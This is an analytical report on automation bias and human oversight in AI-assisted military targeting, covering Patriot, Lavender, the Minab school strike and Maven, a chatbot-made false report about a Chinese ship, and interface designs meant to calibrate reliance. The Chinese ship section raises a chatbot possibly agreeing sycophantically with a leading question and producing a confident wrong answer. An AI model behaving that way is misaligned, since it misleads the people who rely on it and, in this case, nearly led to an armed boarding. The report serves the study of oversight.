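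Without the patrol details, outsiders cannot work out how likely it was that an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas was an F-14. According to the inquiry, US ships in the region issued 150 warnings in the month before the shootdown, including 125 to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. These warnings do not represent overall traffic, because ships mostly warned aircraft that already looked suspicious. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the area's air traffic control centre in a single week that July. A crew that knew only the warning figures would still have expected a fighter.

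Successful overrides are the largest gap in the record. The table shows what usually happens when Patriot classifies a track as a missile.

| What the track is | Crew fires | Crew holds fire |
|---|---|---|
| A missile | The Army records an intercept | A missile may get through, and someone investigates |
| A friendly aircraft | Someone investigates a friendly-fire loss | The aircraft lands, and usually nobody publishes anything |

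The accident files for two friendly-fire losses would look the same whether there had been two false classifications and crews had caught neither, or 200 and crews had caught 198 (99%).

The real number was probably higher than two. CBS-11 News (2004), whose reporter had been embedded with a Patriot battery, found evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming threats. But no published inquiry includes figures on how often this happened or how often crews held their fire.

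Hawley gives Patriot's friendly-fire rate as 18%, because two of the 11 engagements by US units were against allied aircraft. With so few engagements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The rate per coalition sortie was about one in 20,000. Neither figure measures how well crews were checking the system, which would require knowing the share of false classifications they accepted.

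## What is known from Gaza and the war with Iran?

Most of what is known about Gaza and the war with Iran comes from officers and officials who spoke to journalists anonymously. Nothing public is comparable to the inquiries into the Vincennes and the Tornado, which let outsiders compare what the equipment recorded with what the crews believed. Each main claim below therefore carries one of three grades. *Official* means a government or armed force has stated it publicly. *Reported* means journalists attribute it to officials or documents and nobody responsible has publicly denied it. *Disputed* means someone in a position to know has denied it, or accounts conflict. An official claim isn't necessarily more accurate than a reported one.

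### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at its peak it marked about 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred names by hand and found that roughly 90% were correct. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, cites this reporting as a case of staff acting as a "rubber stamp".

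The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently.

| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| Lavender exists, and analysts use it when identifying targets | Official |
| It scored people and marked about 37,000 as suspected militants | Disputed |
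| Officers often approved a name in about 20 seconds | Disputed |
| About 10% of the names were wrong | Reported, from an unpublished internal check |
| The army accepted more risk to civilians after 7 October 2023 | Official that the rules changed; the numbers are reported |

The military's and the officers' accounts could both be accurate. A database that cross-references sources can also produce a score. The military described what its rules require of analysts, while the officers described what they and their colleagues did.

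If the officers are right about the check, it could have improved the list only slightly. Suppose that 10 of every 100 names are wrong and that two of those 10 are women. Reviewers who checked only the target's sex would reject those two names and agree with the system on the other 98, of which eight, or just over 8%, would still be wrong.

The often-repeated 10% figure is also uncertain. If staff checked 300 names and found 30 wrong, the true rate could plausibly be between about 7% and 14%. A larger uncertainty is how they decided that a name was right. If they consulted the same phone records that produced the score, they would have missed the errors those records caused.

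### The thresholds behind the list

The officers who spoke to +972 said that the number of people marked changed constantly because it depended on where the army set the cut-off score. The names added by lowering the cut-off are usually the least certain. For example, if a high cut-off gave 20,000 names with 5% wrong, and a lower one gave the reported 37,000 with 10% wrong, the number of wrong names would rise from 1,000 to 3,700. That means 2,700 of the 17,000 added names, or 16%, would be wrong. A commander who heard only the 10% average would underestimate the error rate among the added names.

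Commanders also set the number of civilians a strike may endanger. The New York Times' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters* (2024) reported that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. The officers who spoke to +972 gave a similar figure of 15 or 20 for a strike on a junior militant. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces acted lawfully.

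This second limit can matter far more than the error rate. In an invented example, an army carries out 100 strikes on homes, each killing 10 bystanders, and 10 of the strikes target the wrong man.

| | Civilians killed when the target is right | Civilians killed when the target is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bystanders per strike | 900 | 110 | 1,010 |
| Same, but no mistaken identities | 900 | 0 | 900 |
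| 2 bystanders per strike, same mistakes | 180 | 30 | 210 |

In the example, perfect identification would reduce civilian deaths by 11% and the lower limit would reduce them by 79%. The 79% figure assumes that every strike still goes ahead, but in practice commanders would have to wait for many of the targets to leave home or use a smaller weapon.

Policy therefore explains the reported facts better than automation bias does. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name because the procedure requires no more is obeying an order. A commander who has seen the 10% figure and accepts it is making a moral and legal decision about how many wrong deaths to tolerate, not overrating the system.

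Automation bias would explain the approvals if officers had the time and authority to reject names but still approved ones that the evidence they had contradicted. Some may well have done so, since a person can both obey a rule and trust a machine too much. Distinguishing obedience from automation bias would require the approval log, with the time spent and the share of names rejected each day, and the dates on which the rules and cut-offs changed. A sudden drop in rejections on the day the army relaxed the check would suggest that the order caused it. If rejections had fallen gradually over several weeks under the same rules and workload, automation bias would be a better explanation, provided the list was not becoming more accurate.

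### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC).

The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) draws on officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who described an accumulation of small decisions rather than one catastrophic one. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* adds details from Bloomberg's reporting on the same investigation. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) attributes the account of the alerts to three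 sources who spoke to CNN.

| Link in the chain | Grade |
|---|---|
| The main targeting database still listed the site as an IRGC facility, years after a wall had separated the school from the base | Reported |
| In 2019 an analyst noted changes at the site in a system that was not connected to that database | Reported |
| The target-development platform repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and officials passed over the warnings for "expediency" | Reported |
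| US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which shortened the time for checking each one | Reported |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site; a review was not mandatory, and cuts had left Central Command with one such specialist | Reported |
| Some staff expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence | Reported |
| Maven was partly at fault | Disputed by Palantir |
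| People make the final decision on every strike | Official, as a general statement |
| The United States carried out this strike | Disputed by the president |

Responsibility for the incident in the last row is disputed. Press reports say that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. President Trump nevertheless told reporters "I don't think it was us", according to the Associated Press article *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. The dispute is more political than factual, since almost all the published evidence points to an American strike.

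Accounts differ on what the analyst wrote. The Free Press Journal reports that the analyst noted modifications to the site, while an American official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school. A new wall and entrance would also suit a barracks or a clinic, so a note about them should have prompted another look, but a note identifying the building as a school should have taken it off the list.

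The note didn't reach the official target database, partly because the software is old. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Its replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. According to CNN's sources, a separate surveillance tool also detected the changes, but those findings didn't reach the database either.

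### Many reviewers, one record

Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers, lawyers and commanders reportedly all reviewed the target. The New Indian Express notes that confidence in the military classification stayed high at each stage. Five reviewers who read the same database entry and look at the same old picture may all work carefully and still approve the school as a target every time, because their chances of catching the error aren't independent. If each had an independent 50% chance of spotting a wrong classification, it would get past all five only about 3% of the time.

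The New York Times found that targeting officials had used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. Someone who saw only such images and an entry reading "IRGC facility" would reasonably conclude that the site was military. In the Minab case, officials seem to have correctly read out-of-date information, unlike in Kabul, where people watched accurate live video for hours and misread it.

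Evidence of the school was easy to find, but nobody looked for it. Commercial satellite images from around 2018 showed bright paint, a football field and other signs of children. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that, according to Reuters, a scan of Iranian business listings also turned up the school.

Planners had to assess more than 1,000 potential targets within days, but time pressure is perhaps a smaller part of the answer than that number suggests. If 20 analysts worked 12 hours a day for three days, they would have about 43 minutes for each target. That is enough to compare a recent image with an old one, but not to research every building in a compound. The real staffing and hours are unknown, and the same people presumably had other work. But these were fixed sites on a list that Central Command had compiled over decades,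 so staff could have checked many of them months earlier.

American doctrine allows commanders to skip *target vetting*, a step that tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to omit this step on the first day of a campaign, but according to The Decoder, it remains unclear whether anyone requested vetting. Military experts told Albergotti that people would normally review targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours and send anything odd for computer analysis that compares old and new images. They didn't know whether this had happened.

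### What staff expected Maven to check

Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff trusted Maven too much and expected it to catch stale or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is responsible for data quality. They added that users can come to expect an AI system to do things its contract doesn't require.

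If both accounts are accurate, the staff relied on the software for a check that the supplier had left to them. This can be worse than having no software, because people do less checking themselves when they believe there is a second check. In the following illustration, 20 of 1,000 targets have a dangerously outdated entry.

| | Outdated entries that staff catch | Outdated entries that the software catches afterwards | Left on the list |
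|---|---|---|---|
| Careful staff, no software check | 80% | none | 4 |
| Relaxed staff, as they imagine it | 40% | 90% | about 1 |
| Relaxed staff, as it really is | 40% | none | 12 |

Staff who trusted the imagined check would think they had made the list safer, when they had tripled the number of dangerous entries. Their relaxation would be reasonable if Maven did what they supposed, so their mistake would be their earlier belief about what the system does.

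The same belief changes how an operator interprets a screen with no warning. Suppose 2% of entries are outdated. If a system catches 90% of them and never raises a false alarm, an entry without a warning has about a 0.2% chance of being outdated. If the system doesn't check the age of its data, the operator sees the same screen, but the chance is still 2%.

This fits the definition of automation bias and would count as an omission error, but it differs from the errors in most of the experiments, where participants overestimated how often an adviser was right. Here, Maven may have correctly done everything it was built to do, such as retrieving the entry, ranking it and matching it with a weapon. Telling staff that AI makes mistakes would not have helped much, because they needed to know that a particular check was missing. Lee and See called for this *specificity* in an operator's trust.

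CNN's account complicates this explanation. If the platform warned users to re-verify old intelligence, software was checking at least the age of the data, and people overrode the warnings. The two accounts may describe different tools, since the sources placed the alerts in a "target-development platform" and the published summaries don't name it as Maven. The accounts may also describe different people. An officer preparing the target could have dismissed an alert, and a planner who later saw the target in Maven without a warning could have assumed there was no problem.

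Dismissing an alert isn't always careless. If most entries on a list compiled over decades are old, an alert based on age will appear on most of them and do little to identify which are wrong. Staff who have cleared hundreds of harmless alerts will probably clear the next one faster. But such an alert can still deserve attention when ignoring it could lead to a missile hitting a school, and responding to this one only meant taking a fresh look.

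### Human error or AI error

Three weeks after the strike, Albergotti reported that people were to blame, citing former military officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign. On this view, analysts missed changes in satellite images or failed to record them, and the military at the time used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites already on a list. AI might have prevented the strike, because it can compare far more images and public records than human staff can. Lawfare likewise blames the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, not the presence of AI.

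Later reporting supports the first half of this view. The wrong classification predates Maven's use in this war, and no published evidence suggests that a model produced it. But according to The Free Press Journal, Maven also processed the school along with the other sites and recommended it as a target for the first day. An automated ranking may therefore have given priority to an entry that people had put on the list earlier.

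Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can amplify existing failures without creating them. The simplest way is by increasing the number of strikes. Suppose, for illustration, that one entry in 500 on a target list is a civilian site wrongly listed as military. On average, 100 strikes would hit 0.2 such sites and 1,000 strikes would hit two, even if the error rate stayed the same and nobody trusted the software too much. Whether this applies to Minab depends on whether planners without Maven would have struck fewer sites that day, and whether the school would still have been among them. It might have been, because planners could have given a base near the Strait of Hormuz high priority without Maven.

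The language model's role is also unclear. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

Nearly everyone accepts that people approved the target. They disagree about what those people knew and which checks they thought somebody or something else had done. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports Cooper's statement that a human always makes the final decision, and the retired general David Petraeus expressed a similar belief about this strike in October, but neither statement settles who was at fault.

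The Pentagon's investigators have examined databases, images, communications and computer logs, so they can probably answer this. Different contents would support different explanations.

| What the logs might show about the school | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| No alert appeared, and reviewers treated Maven's silence as a check | Misplaced expectation, leading to an omission error |
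| An alert appeared, and someone dismissed it within seconds | Time pressure, an order to skip re-verification, or habit after many harmless alerts |
| Reviewers opened a recent picture and still saw a military site | Anchoring on the old classification, or confirmation bias |
| Reviewers saw only the old picture and the old entry | Missing information, with no bias needed on the reviewers' part |

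On present evidence, the last explanation probably fits most of the reviewers, and a misplaced expectation or time pressure fits whoever decided that the old entry did not need rechecking. Confirmation bias has the least support, because nobody has reported that the staff searched for evidence that the school was a military target or explained away signs of children.

### The unpublished inquiry and the changes to Maven

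An early finding came out within weeks. According to the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, and investigators did not yet know why nobody had double-checked the data.

The full investigation began in March. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, and an official told CNN that the command then wanted to look further because the failures went back years, according to Egypt Independent. Cooper promised Congress transparency in May. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the findings were still unpublished on 23 October, and Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports the same for 26 November. Less than a month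 after the Kabul strike, the Defense Department had accepted responsibility and described its operations. A UN fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime.

The military changed its tools before publishing its findings. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff also use more public information about civilian activity and follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

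These changes address the right problem. A search of public listings would have found this school, and software can run that search on every target in a list of 1,000. But Maven still can't correct the authoritative database, so a person has to act on its flag, and in February people reportedly passed over similar warnings. If the new flags pick out real contradictions instead of marking every old entry, staff will have more reason to take them seriously.

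The changes also make the staff's mistaken expectation partly correct, which may make it more tempting. In the earlier illustration, suppose the software now catches 60% of the outdated entries that relaxed staff miss. Of 20 outdated entries, the staff would miss 12, and the software would miss about five of those. That is far better than missing all 12, but slightly worse than the four that careful staff would miss without software. The military could find out which case it is in by planting known civilian sites, labelled as military, in a practice list. It has not published how many outdated entries Maven now catches.

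### The report on a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen revealed the episode for CNN in September, and Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises their sources' accounts.

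An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked at the report more closely and discovered how the analyst had made it.

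This account comes from press reporting. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command responded to CNN, and nobody has publicly denied the account. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so the statement that the report was "entirely false" relies on a source. It is also unknown whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. That may matter little, since a former senior official described the government's tools as mostly copies of commercial ones, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

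The second use of AI added no evidence, but it changed how readers would treat the claim. Officers trust the standard format because an analyst has normally weighed the sources behind such a report. Suppose a ship like this one has a 1% chance of carrying nuclear components. Suppose also that a properly researched report that it is carrying them has a likelihood ratio of 50, and a chatbot's unchecked answer to the same effect has a ratio of 3.

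| What the reader thinks the claim rests on | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's unchecked answer | 3/99 | 3% |
| An analyst's researched report | 50/99 | 34% |

A one-in-three chance of stopping a nuclear shipment might justify boarding a ship, while a 3% chance justifies only rereading the manifest. Reformatting the answer should have left readers' estimate at 3%, but they had no way to know that because they could not tell from the format how little work was behind it. Before language models, writing a convincing report took enough effort that baseless ones were fairly rare. A model can now produce a report that looks just as convincing in seconds, whatever the content.

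Keating calls the episode an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, who made a commission error by passing on wrong advice, but not of the officers who prepared the boarding. They apparently learned only at the end that AI had helped produce the report, so they thought they were relying on a colleague's work. Their mistake resembles that of the Central Command staff who expected Maven to catch stale data. Both groups assumed the product had been checked because it looked finished.

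Other explanations could account for the analyst's part. The United States was fighting a war that it justified by Iran's nuclear ambitions, so the analyst may have shown confirmation bias by asking a leading question, and the system may have shown sycophancy by agreeing. The source material may have been ambiguous, since many industrial goods have both civilian and nuclear uses. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that the technology increases the pressure to produce reports quickly, and an analyst under that pressure might have doubted the answer and sent it anyway. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs wargames at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

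With the chat log, an investigator could distinguish most of these explanations. A neutral question followed by a confident wrong answer would suggest that the model made the error and the analyst relied on it. A question such as "which of these items could be for a weapons programme?" would suggest that the error began with the analyst's hunch. The log would also show whether the analyst asked for a source, and the original reporting on the manifest would show whether a careful human reader could have made the same mistake.

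Unlike most successful overrides, this one became public, and it shows that a human check can stop a mistaken operation at a very late stage. The most important gap is that CNN's report doesn't explain exactly how officials discovered the error, as Keating notes. If the military always traces a report to its sources before boarding a foreign ship, the check worked as designed, though uncomfortably late. But if one officer happened to wonder about the cargo, the next false report may get through. One of CNN's sources said this was not the only such error, and officials said that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before an operation relies on it.

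## Which displays and review procedures improve reliance?

The officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship could not tell from the report that its main claim came from a chatbot, which a label would have shown. Armed forces can change what a screen shows, or the steps a nomination goes through, without waiting for a better model. But each measure takes time, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

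### Recording the operator's judgement first

The simplest measure is to hide the system's box and label until the analyst has looked at the picture and entered a judgement, such as "30% launcher, more likely a tanker". The label then can't influence the analyst's first reading, as it did in the earlier example when the figure rose from 57% to 80%. Searching the whole picture before any boxes appear can also catch omission errors, because the analyst hasn't yet taken the lack of a box as a sign that there is nothing to find.

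Having people answer first does not stop them from abandoning a correct answer. In a study by Holbrook and colleagues, students made each identification before the robot did, but when the robot disagreed, they still reversed most of their identifications.

The more certain benefit is a record of what the analyst estimated before and after seeing the software's label. If the estimate rose from 30% to 75%, the commander can see that most of the analyst's confidence came from the software.

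Recording a judgement on 1,000 pictures at 45 seconds each would take 12.5 hours. A unit that can't spare that time could hide the software's label on a random tenth of the pictures, which would take an hour and a quarter. This would show how often its analysts and the software disagree when neither has influenced the other, but it would protect only the judgements in that sample. Analysts can also anchor on their first answer and reject good advice.

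### Telling operators how reliable the system is

Researchers have studied reliability with an infantry device that helps soldiers avoid shooting their own side. A unit on the rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If there is no reply, the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed, as the Tornado's had. How strongly a soldier should take a missing reply as a sign of an enemy depends on how often targets that don't reply are enemies.

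Suppose shooting a friend is nine times as bad as letting an enemy go, and every target is one or the other. The soldier's own view of the target should then favour "enemy" by at least this likelihood ratio before the soldier fires:

$$\text{ratio needed} = 9 \times \frac{\text{chance that a silent target is a friend}}{\text{chance that a silent target is an enemy}}$$

If 60% of silent targets are enemies, the ratio is 9 × 40/60, or 6. If 90% are, it is 1. A soldier who doesn't know which figure applies can't know how much evidence to demand. (These figures are illustrative.)

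In *Trust and reliance on an automated combat identification system* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested whether telling people how reliable an aid is improves their reliance on it. Participants did a simulated shooting task with aids of differing reliability, and only some were told the aid's reliability. The researchers measured reliance much as in the calculation above, by comparing how readily people fired with how readily they should have fired given the aid's reliability. According to *Combat Identification (15au)*, Bryant's 2009 summary of the Canadian research programme that included this work, participants were poor at estimating the reliability themselves. Those who were told the true figure trusted the aid and relied on it more appropriately.

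The experiment also showed why a questionnaire is a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. People who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and people who trusted it tended to rely on it, but belief in the aid's reliability was not closely correlated with reliance on it. In a follow-up, making the simulated aid work more like a real prototype changed how much people trusted it but generally not how much they relied on it.

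Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson then studied how to display reliability, publishing the work in full in 2011. They compared a graphic that faded as reliability fell with one that showed reliability as a proportion. They also compared showing reliability in the same symbol as the identification with showing it in a separate symbol. Bryant reports that the fading graphic made people better at telling friend from enemy, and that combining reliability and identification in one symbol made their reliance more appropriate.

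A display for image analysts could show low confidence by drawing a fainter box around a possible truck, instead of putting a percentage in the corner of the screen. Once built, the display takes almost no staff time. But a tired analyst might overlook a faint box, so the designers would need to check for that.

These experiments were small simulations in which the researchers set the aid's reliability and so knew it exactly. In a war, someone has to measure that reliability, and it can change with the season.

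### Why a confidence score may not hold

Unlike an overall reliability figure, a confidence score for each case could separate the easy pictures from the hard ones, and so address automation bias where it does harm. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, the AI's wrong answers lowered people's accuracy by 24 percentage points, and telling people when the AI was unsure recovered about six of those points.

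The score helps only if it means what it appears to mean. To check, a staff can collect past labels with scores near 0.95 and count how many were right. If about 95% were, the score is *calibrated* for those conditions. It can fail elsewhere even if the pictures look the same, because launchers may be rarer. Suppose half the vehicles in the test pictures were launchers, but only one truck in 100 is a launcher in the district where the unit now works:

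$$\frac{0.95}{0.05} \times \frac{1}{99} = \frac{19}{99}, \quad \text{a probability of about } 16\%.$$

The screen still shows 0.95. A staff that knows roughly how common launchers are can correct for this, but not for new camouflage, a different camera or smoke, which change how well the model recognises a launcher. To measure that change, the staff needs new test cases from the same conditions.

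Testing 100 recent labels at two minutes each would take over three hours. If 80 were right, the true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%. The test also requires vehicles whose identity someone has since established, and those may be easier to recognise than the rest.

Some systems also estimate whether a picture is like the ones the model learned from. The skin-lesion system in the study by Ventura and colleagues compared how the model processed each new picture, layer by layer, with how it had processed similar training pictures. In one case it gave a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 but a reliability score of only 11. A user can see from the two scores that the model is confident about a picture unlike most of those it was trained on. All participants saw the same kind of display, so the study can't show how much the reliability score helped. In targeting, the method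 would miss a good decoy, since the enemy builds decoys to look like the launchers in the training pictures.

Percentages may not be the best way to show uncertainty. Gardony and colleagues designed a virtual-reality task in which participants use camouflage patterns to classify an approaching soldier as friend or enemy. They modelled the uncertain label above the system's box on displays that show possible outcomes one after another. A label that read "launcher" nine times out of ten and "other" once would be harder to mistake for a certainty, but the operator would have to watch it for several seconds.

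### When explanations make reliance worse

Explanations often make people more willing to accept a system's answer, whether or not it is right, even though explanations are meant to let the operator judge the system's reasons as well as its answer.

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies that provide an early military example. Students at Cameron University viewed slides of terrain at the army base at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also gave an answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable aids. Telling them why the aid might err restored their trust and made them rely on it more, even when that was unwarranted.

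The explanation therefore reduced algorithm aversion regardless of the aid's quality. One likely reason is that an error seems like an exception when people know its cause. An analyst who has heard that shadows confuse the model can blame each mistake on shadows and keep trusting the model in general.

Whether a general rise in reliance is worthwhile depends on the system. Suppose an explanation raises analysts' acceptance rates for both right and wrong labels by 10 percentage points, and that accepting a wrong label is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one.

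| Right labels per 1,000 | Extra right labels accepted | Extra wrong labels accepted | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 95 | 5 | 95 − 45 = 50 better |
| 900 | 90 | 10 | 90 − 90 = no change |
| 600 | 60 | 40 | 60 − 360 = 300 worse |

An explanation of a single label can also mislead, because it can be almost as convincing when the label is wrong. Many image systems explain a label by colouring the parts of the picture that most influenced it. If the model labels a tanker a launcher because of the long shape on its back, the colours will fall on that shape, just as they would on a real launcher. If analysts find the coloured picture convincing for 90% of right labels and 80% of wrong ones, their being convinced is only weak evidence that the label is right (a likelihood ratio of about 1.1). Language models may mislead even more, because they can write a fluent justification for either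 label.

In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but are often not enough to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals. They were more hopeful about getting people to verify the advice themselves.

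Explanations also take time to read. In *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability*, Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh (2026) argue that offline explanations suit time-critical work poorly. They are writing about headsets that overlay AI output on a soldier's or rescuer's view, and the people wearing them can't stop to study a chart.

Explaining the system's limits is probably more useful than explaining its answers. But in Ventura and colleagues' study, even demonstrating that blurring a picture could change the AI's answer had only a small effect on calibration, or how closely people's case-by-case trust matched the AI's performance. On average, the set of cases people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in calibration, and the briefing added about 3%. It made no difference whether the AI was confident or unsure in the briefing's example cases. Participants only rated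 their trust, so the study can't show whether the briefing would have helped anyone reject a wrong answer.

An explanation should help more if the analyst can check it. An analyst who is given "radio signal from this grid square at 10:40" can look up the record and may find that the signal came from a farmhouse. The analyst is more likely to simply agree with an explanation such as "long shape on the rear deck".

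### Pauses and questions

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested *cognitive forcing functions*, which make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. With 199 participants, they compared three versions, in which people decided before seeing the suggestion, waited for it to appear, or saw it only if they asked. Taken together, the three versions reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. Ventura and colleagues, summarising this work, note that asking for an independent judgement first can also improve the joint result.

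Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a unit that chose its software by asking users what they liked would tend to reject the most protective version. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from these designs.

A pause alone may not help much. In Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment, extra time recovered almost none of the lost accuracy, perhaps because people spent it looking at the same evidence in the same way. A specific enough question can lead them to different evidence. An analyst can answer "Are you sure?" with one click, but has to look for details such as hose fittings to answer "If this isn't a launcher, what is it, and which detail rules that out?"

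Some questions should go beyond the label. Benk and Sokol distinguish between choosing among given options, choosing a strategy for deciding, and working out the goals and options themselves. A screen with "accept" and "reject" buttons covers only the first. Whether the staff has to decide now, or could follow the truck until it stops, is a question of strategy. Their argument is conceptual and they didn't test such a screen, but staff can often wait when the target is a truck, though seldom when it is an incoming missile.

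Questions become less effective if they appear every time, because people learn which answer closes the box. Answering a one-minute question on each of 1,000 nominations would also take nearly 17 hours, compared with less than two if it appeared on only a tenth of them. It makes sense to keep questions for cases where the analyst and the system disagree, the picture is unlike those the model was trained on, or a mistake would be especially harmful.

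### Age, source and independence

A display can also show the age and source of each piece of evidence. This addresses a different problem from anchoring, since even someone who reasons perfectly will go wrong if they mistake an old picture for a new one.

*Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) provides the best evidence on age. In the first of two experiments, 24 volunteers played an infantry soldier in a computer simulation and tried to shoot only enemies. They made fewer mistakes with an aid than without one, whether it was a rifle-mounted query device or a hand-held map that marked friendly soldiers with blue dots.

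In the second experiment, another 24 people used only the map, which showed positions 10 seconds old in two of the four blocks of trials. They shot significantly more friends in those blocks. The researchers told them about the delay before one of these blocks, but the warning made no significant difference.

During a 10-second map delay, a soldier walking at 1.5 metres a second moves 15 metres. Someone who sees a friend at a corner before the friend's blue dot has caught up may conclude that the figure is not a friend. The volunteers became more willing to shoot when the map lagged, and they still hit over 90% of the enemies.

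Disclosure may have worked for Wang and colleagues but not here because people can use a reliability figure to decide how much weight to give the aid. To use a warning about a 10-second delay, they must also work out how far each person might have walked, with a possible enemy in view. The order of the blocks may also have mattered, because the warned block always followed the unwarned one and people may have kept the habits they had just formed. The researchers gave the warning in advance and did not mark the delay on the map. A map that drew a widening circle around each old dot might work better, because users would not have to calculate the distance themselves.

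An alert for old evidence should use a different age limit for each kind of target. A two-day-old satellite picture is nearly useless for locating a truck but usually good enough for locating a building. A building's use can change, though. If 2% of the sites on a list change their use each year, an entry has a 2% chance of being wrong after one year and a 13% chance after seven, which was roughly the age of the pictures of the school in Minab.

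The display should group reports that trace back to the same origin, so that the analyst sees "10 reports, 2 sources". It could also mark text that a language model wrote or summarised. The argument for grouping rests mostly on the earlier arithmetic about ten reports from one informant, since none of the combat identification experiments tested such a display. An analyst would need only a few seconds to read it, but the software has to keep the link to the original through every translation and summary. Intelligence agencies also hide their sources from one another, so two reports that appear independent may still come from the same person.

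A new observation, when possible, is better than any label showing how old the information is. The rifle-mounted device had this advantage over the map because it queried the target when the soldier aimed. Maven's new functions for re-checking old intelligence will help most if they lead to a new picture.

### A second person or model to argue against

Another approach is to have a devil's advocate or red team argue that the file misidentifies the target. This addresses confirmation bias because their task is to find contrary evidence that everyone else has stopped looking for.

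A second model given this job can read the file in seconds, but it is likely to make many of the same mistakes if it learned from the same pictures or the same analysts' approvals. Suppose two models each mislabel 100 of 1,000 items, and each item has only two possible labels.

| Share of the first model's errors that the second also makes | Wrong labels the second model disputes | Right labels it disputes | Wrong labels on which both agree |
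|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| 60% | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 90 |

In the top row, only about 1% of the labels on which the models agree are wrong. In the bottom row, about 9% are wrong, which is hardly better than the 10% error rate of one model alone. An analyst who sees two green ticks can't tell which row applies, so the staff has to run both models on old cases with known answers and count how often both are wrong on the same case.

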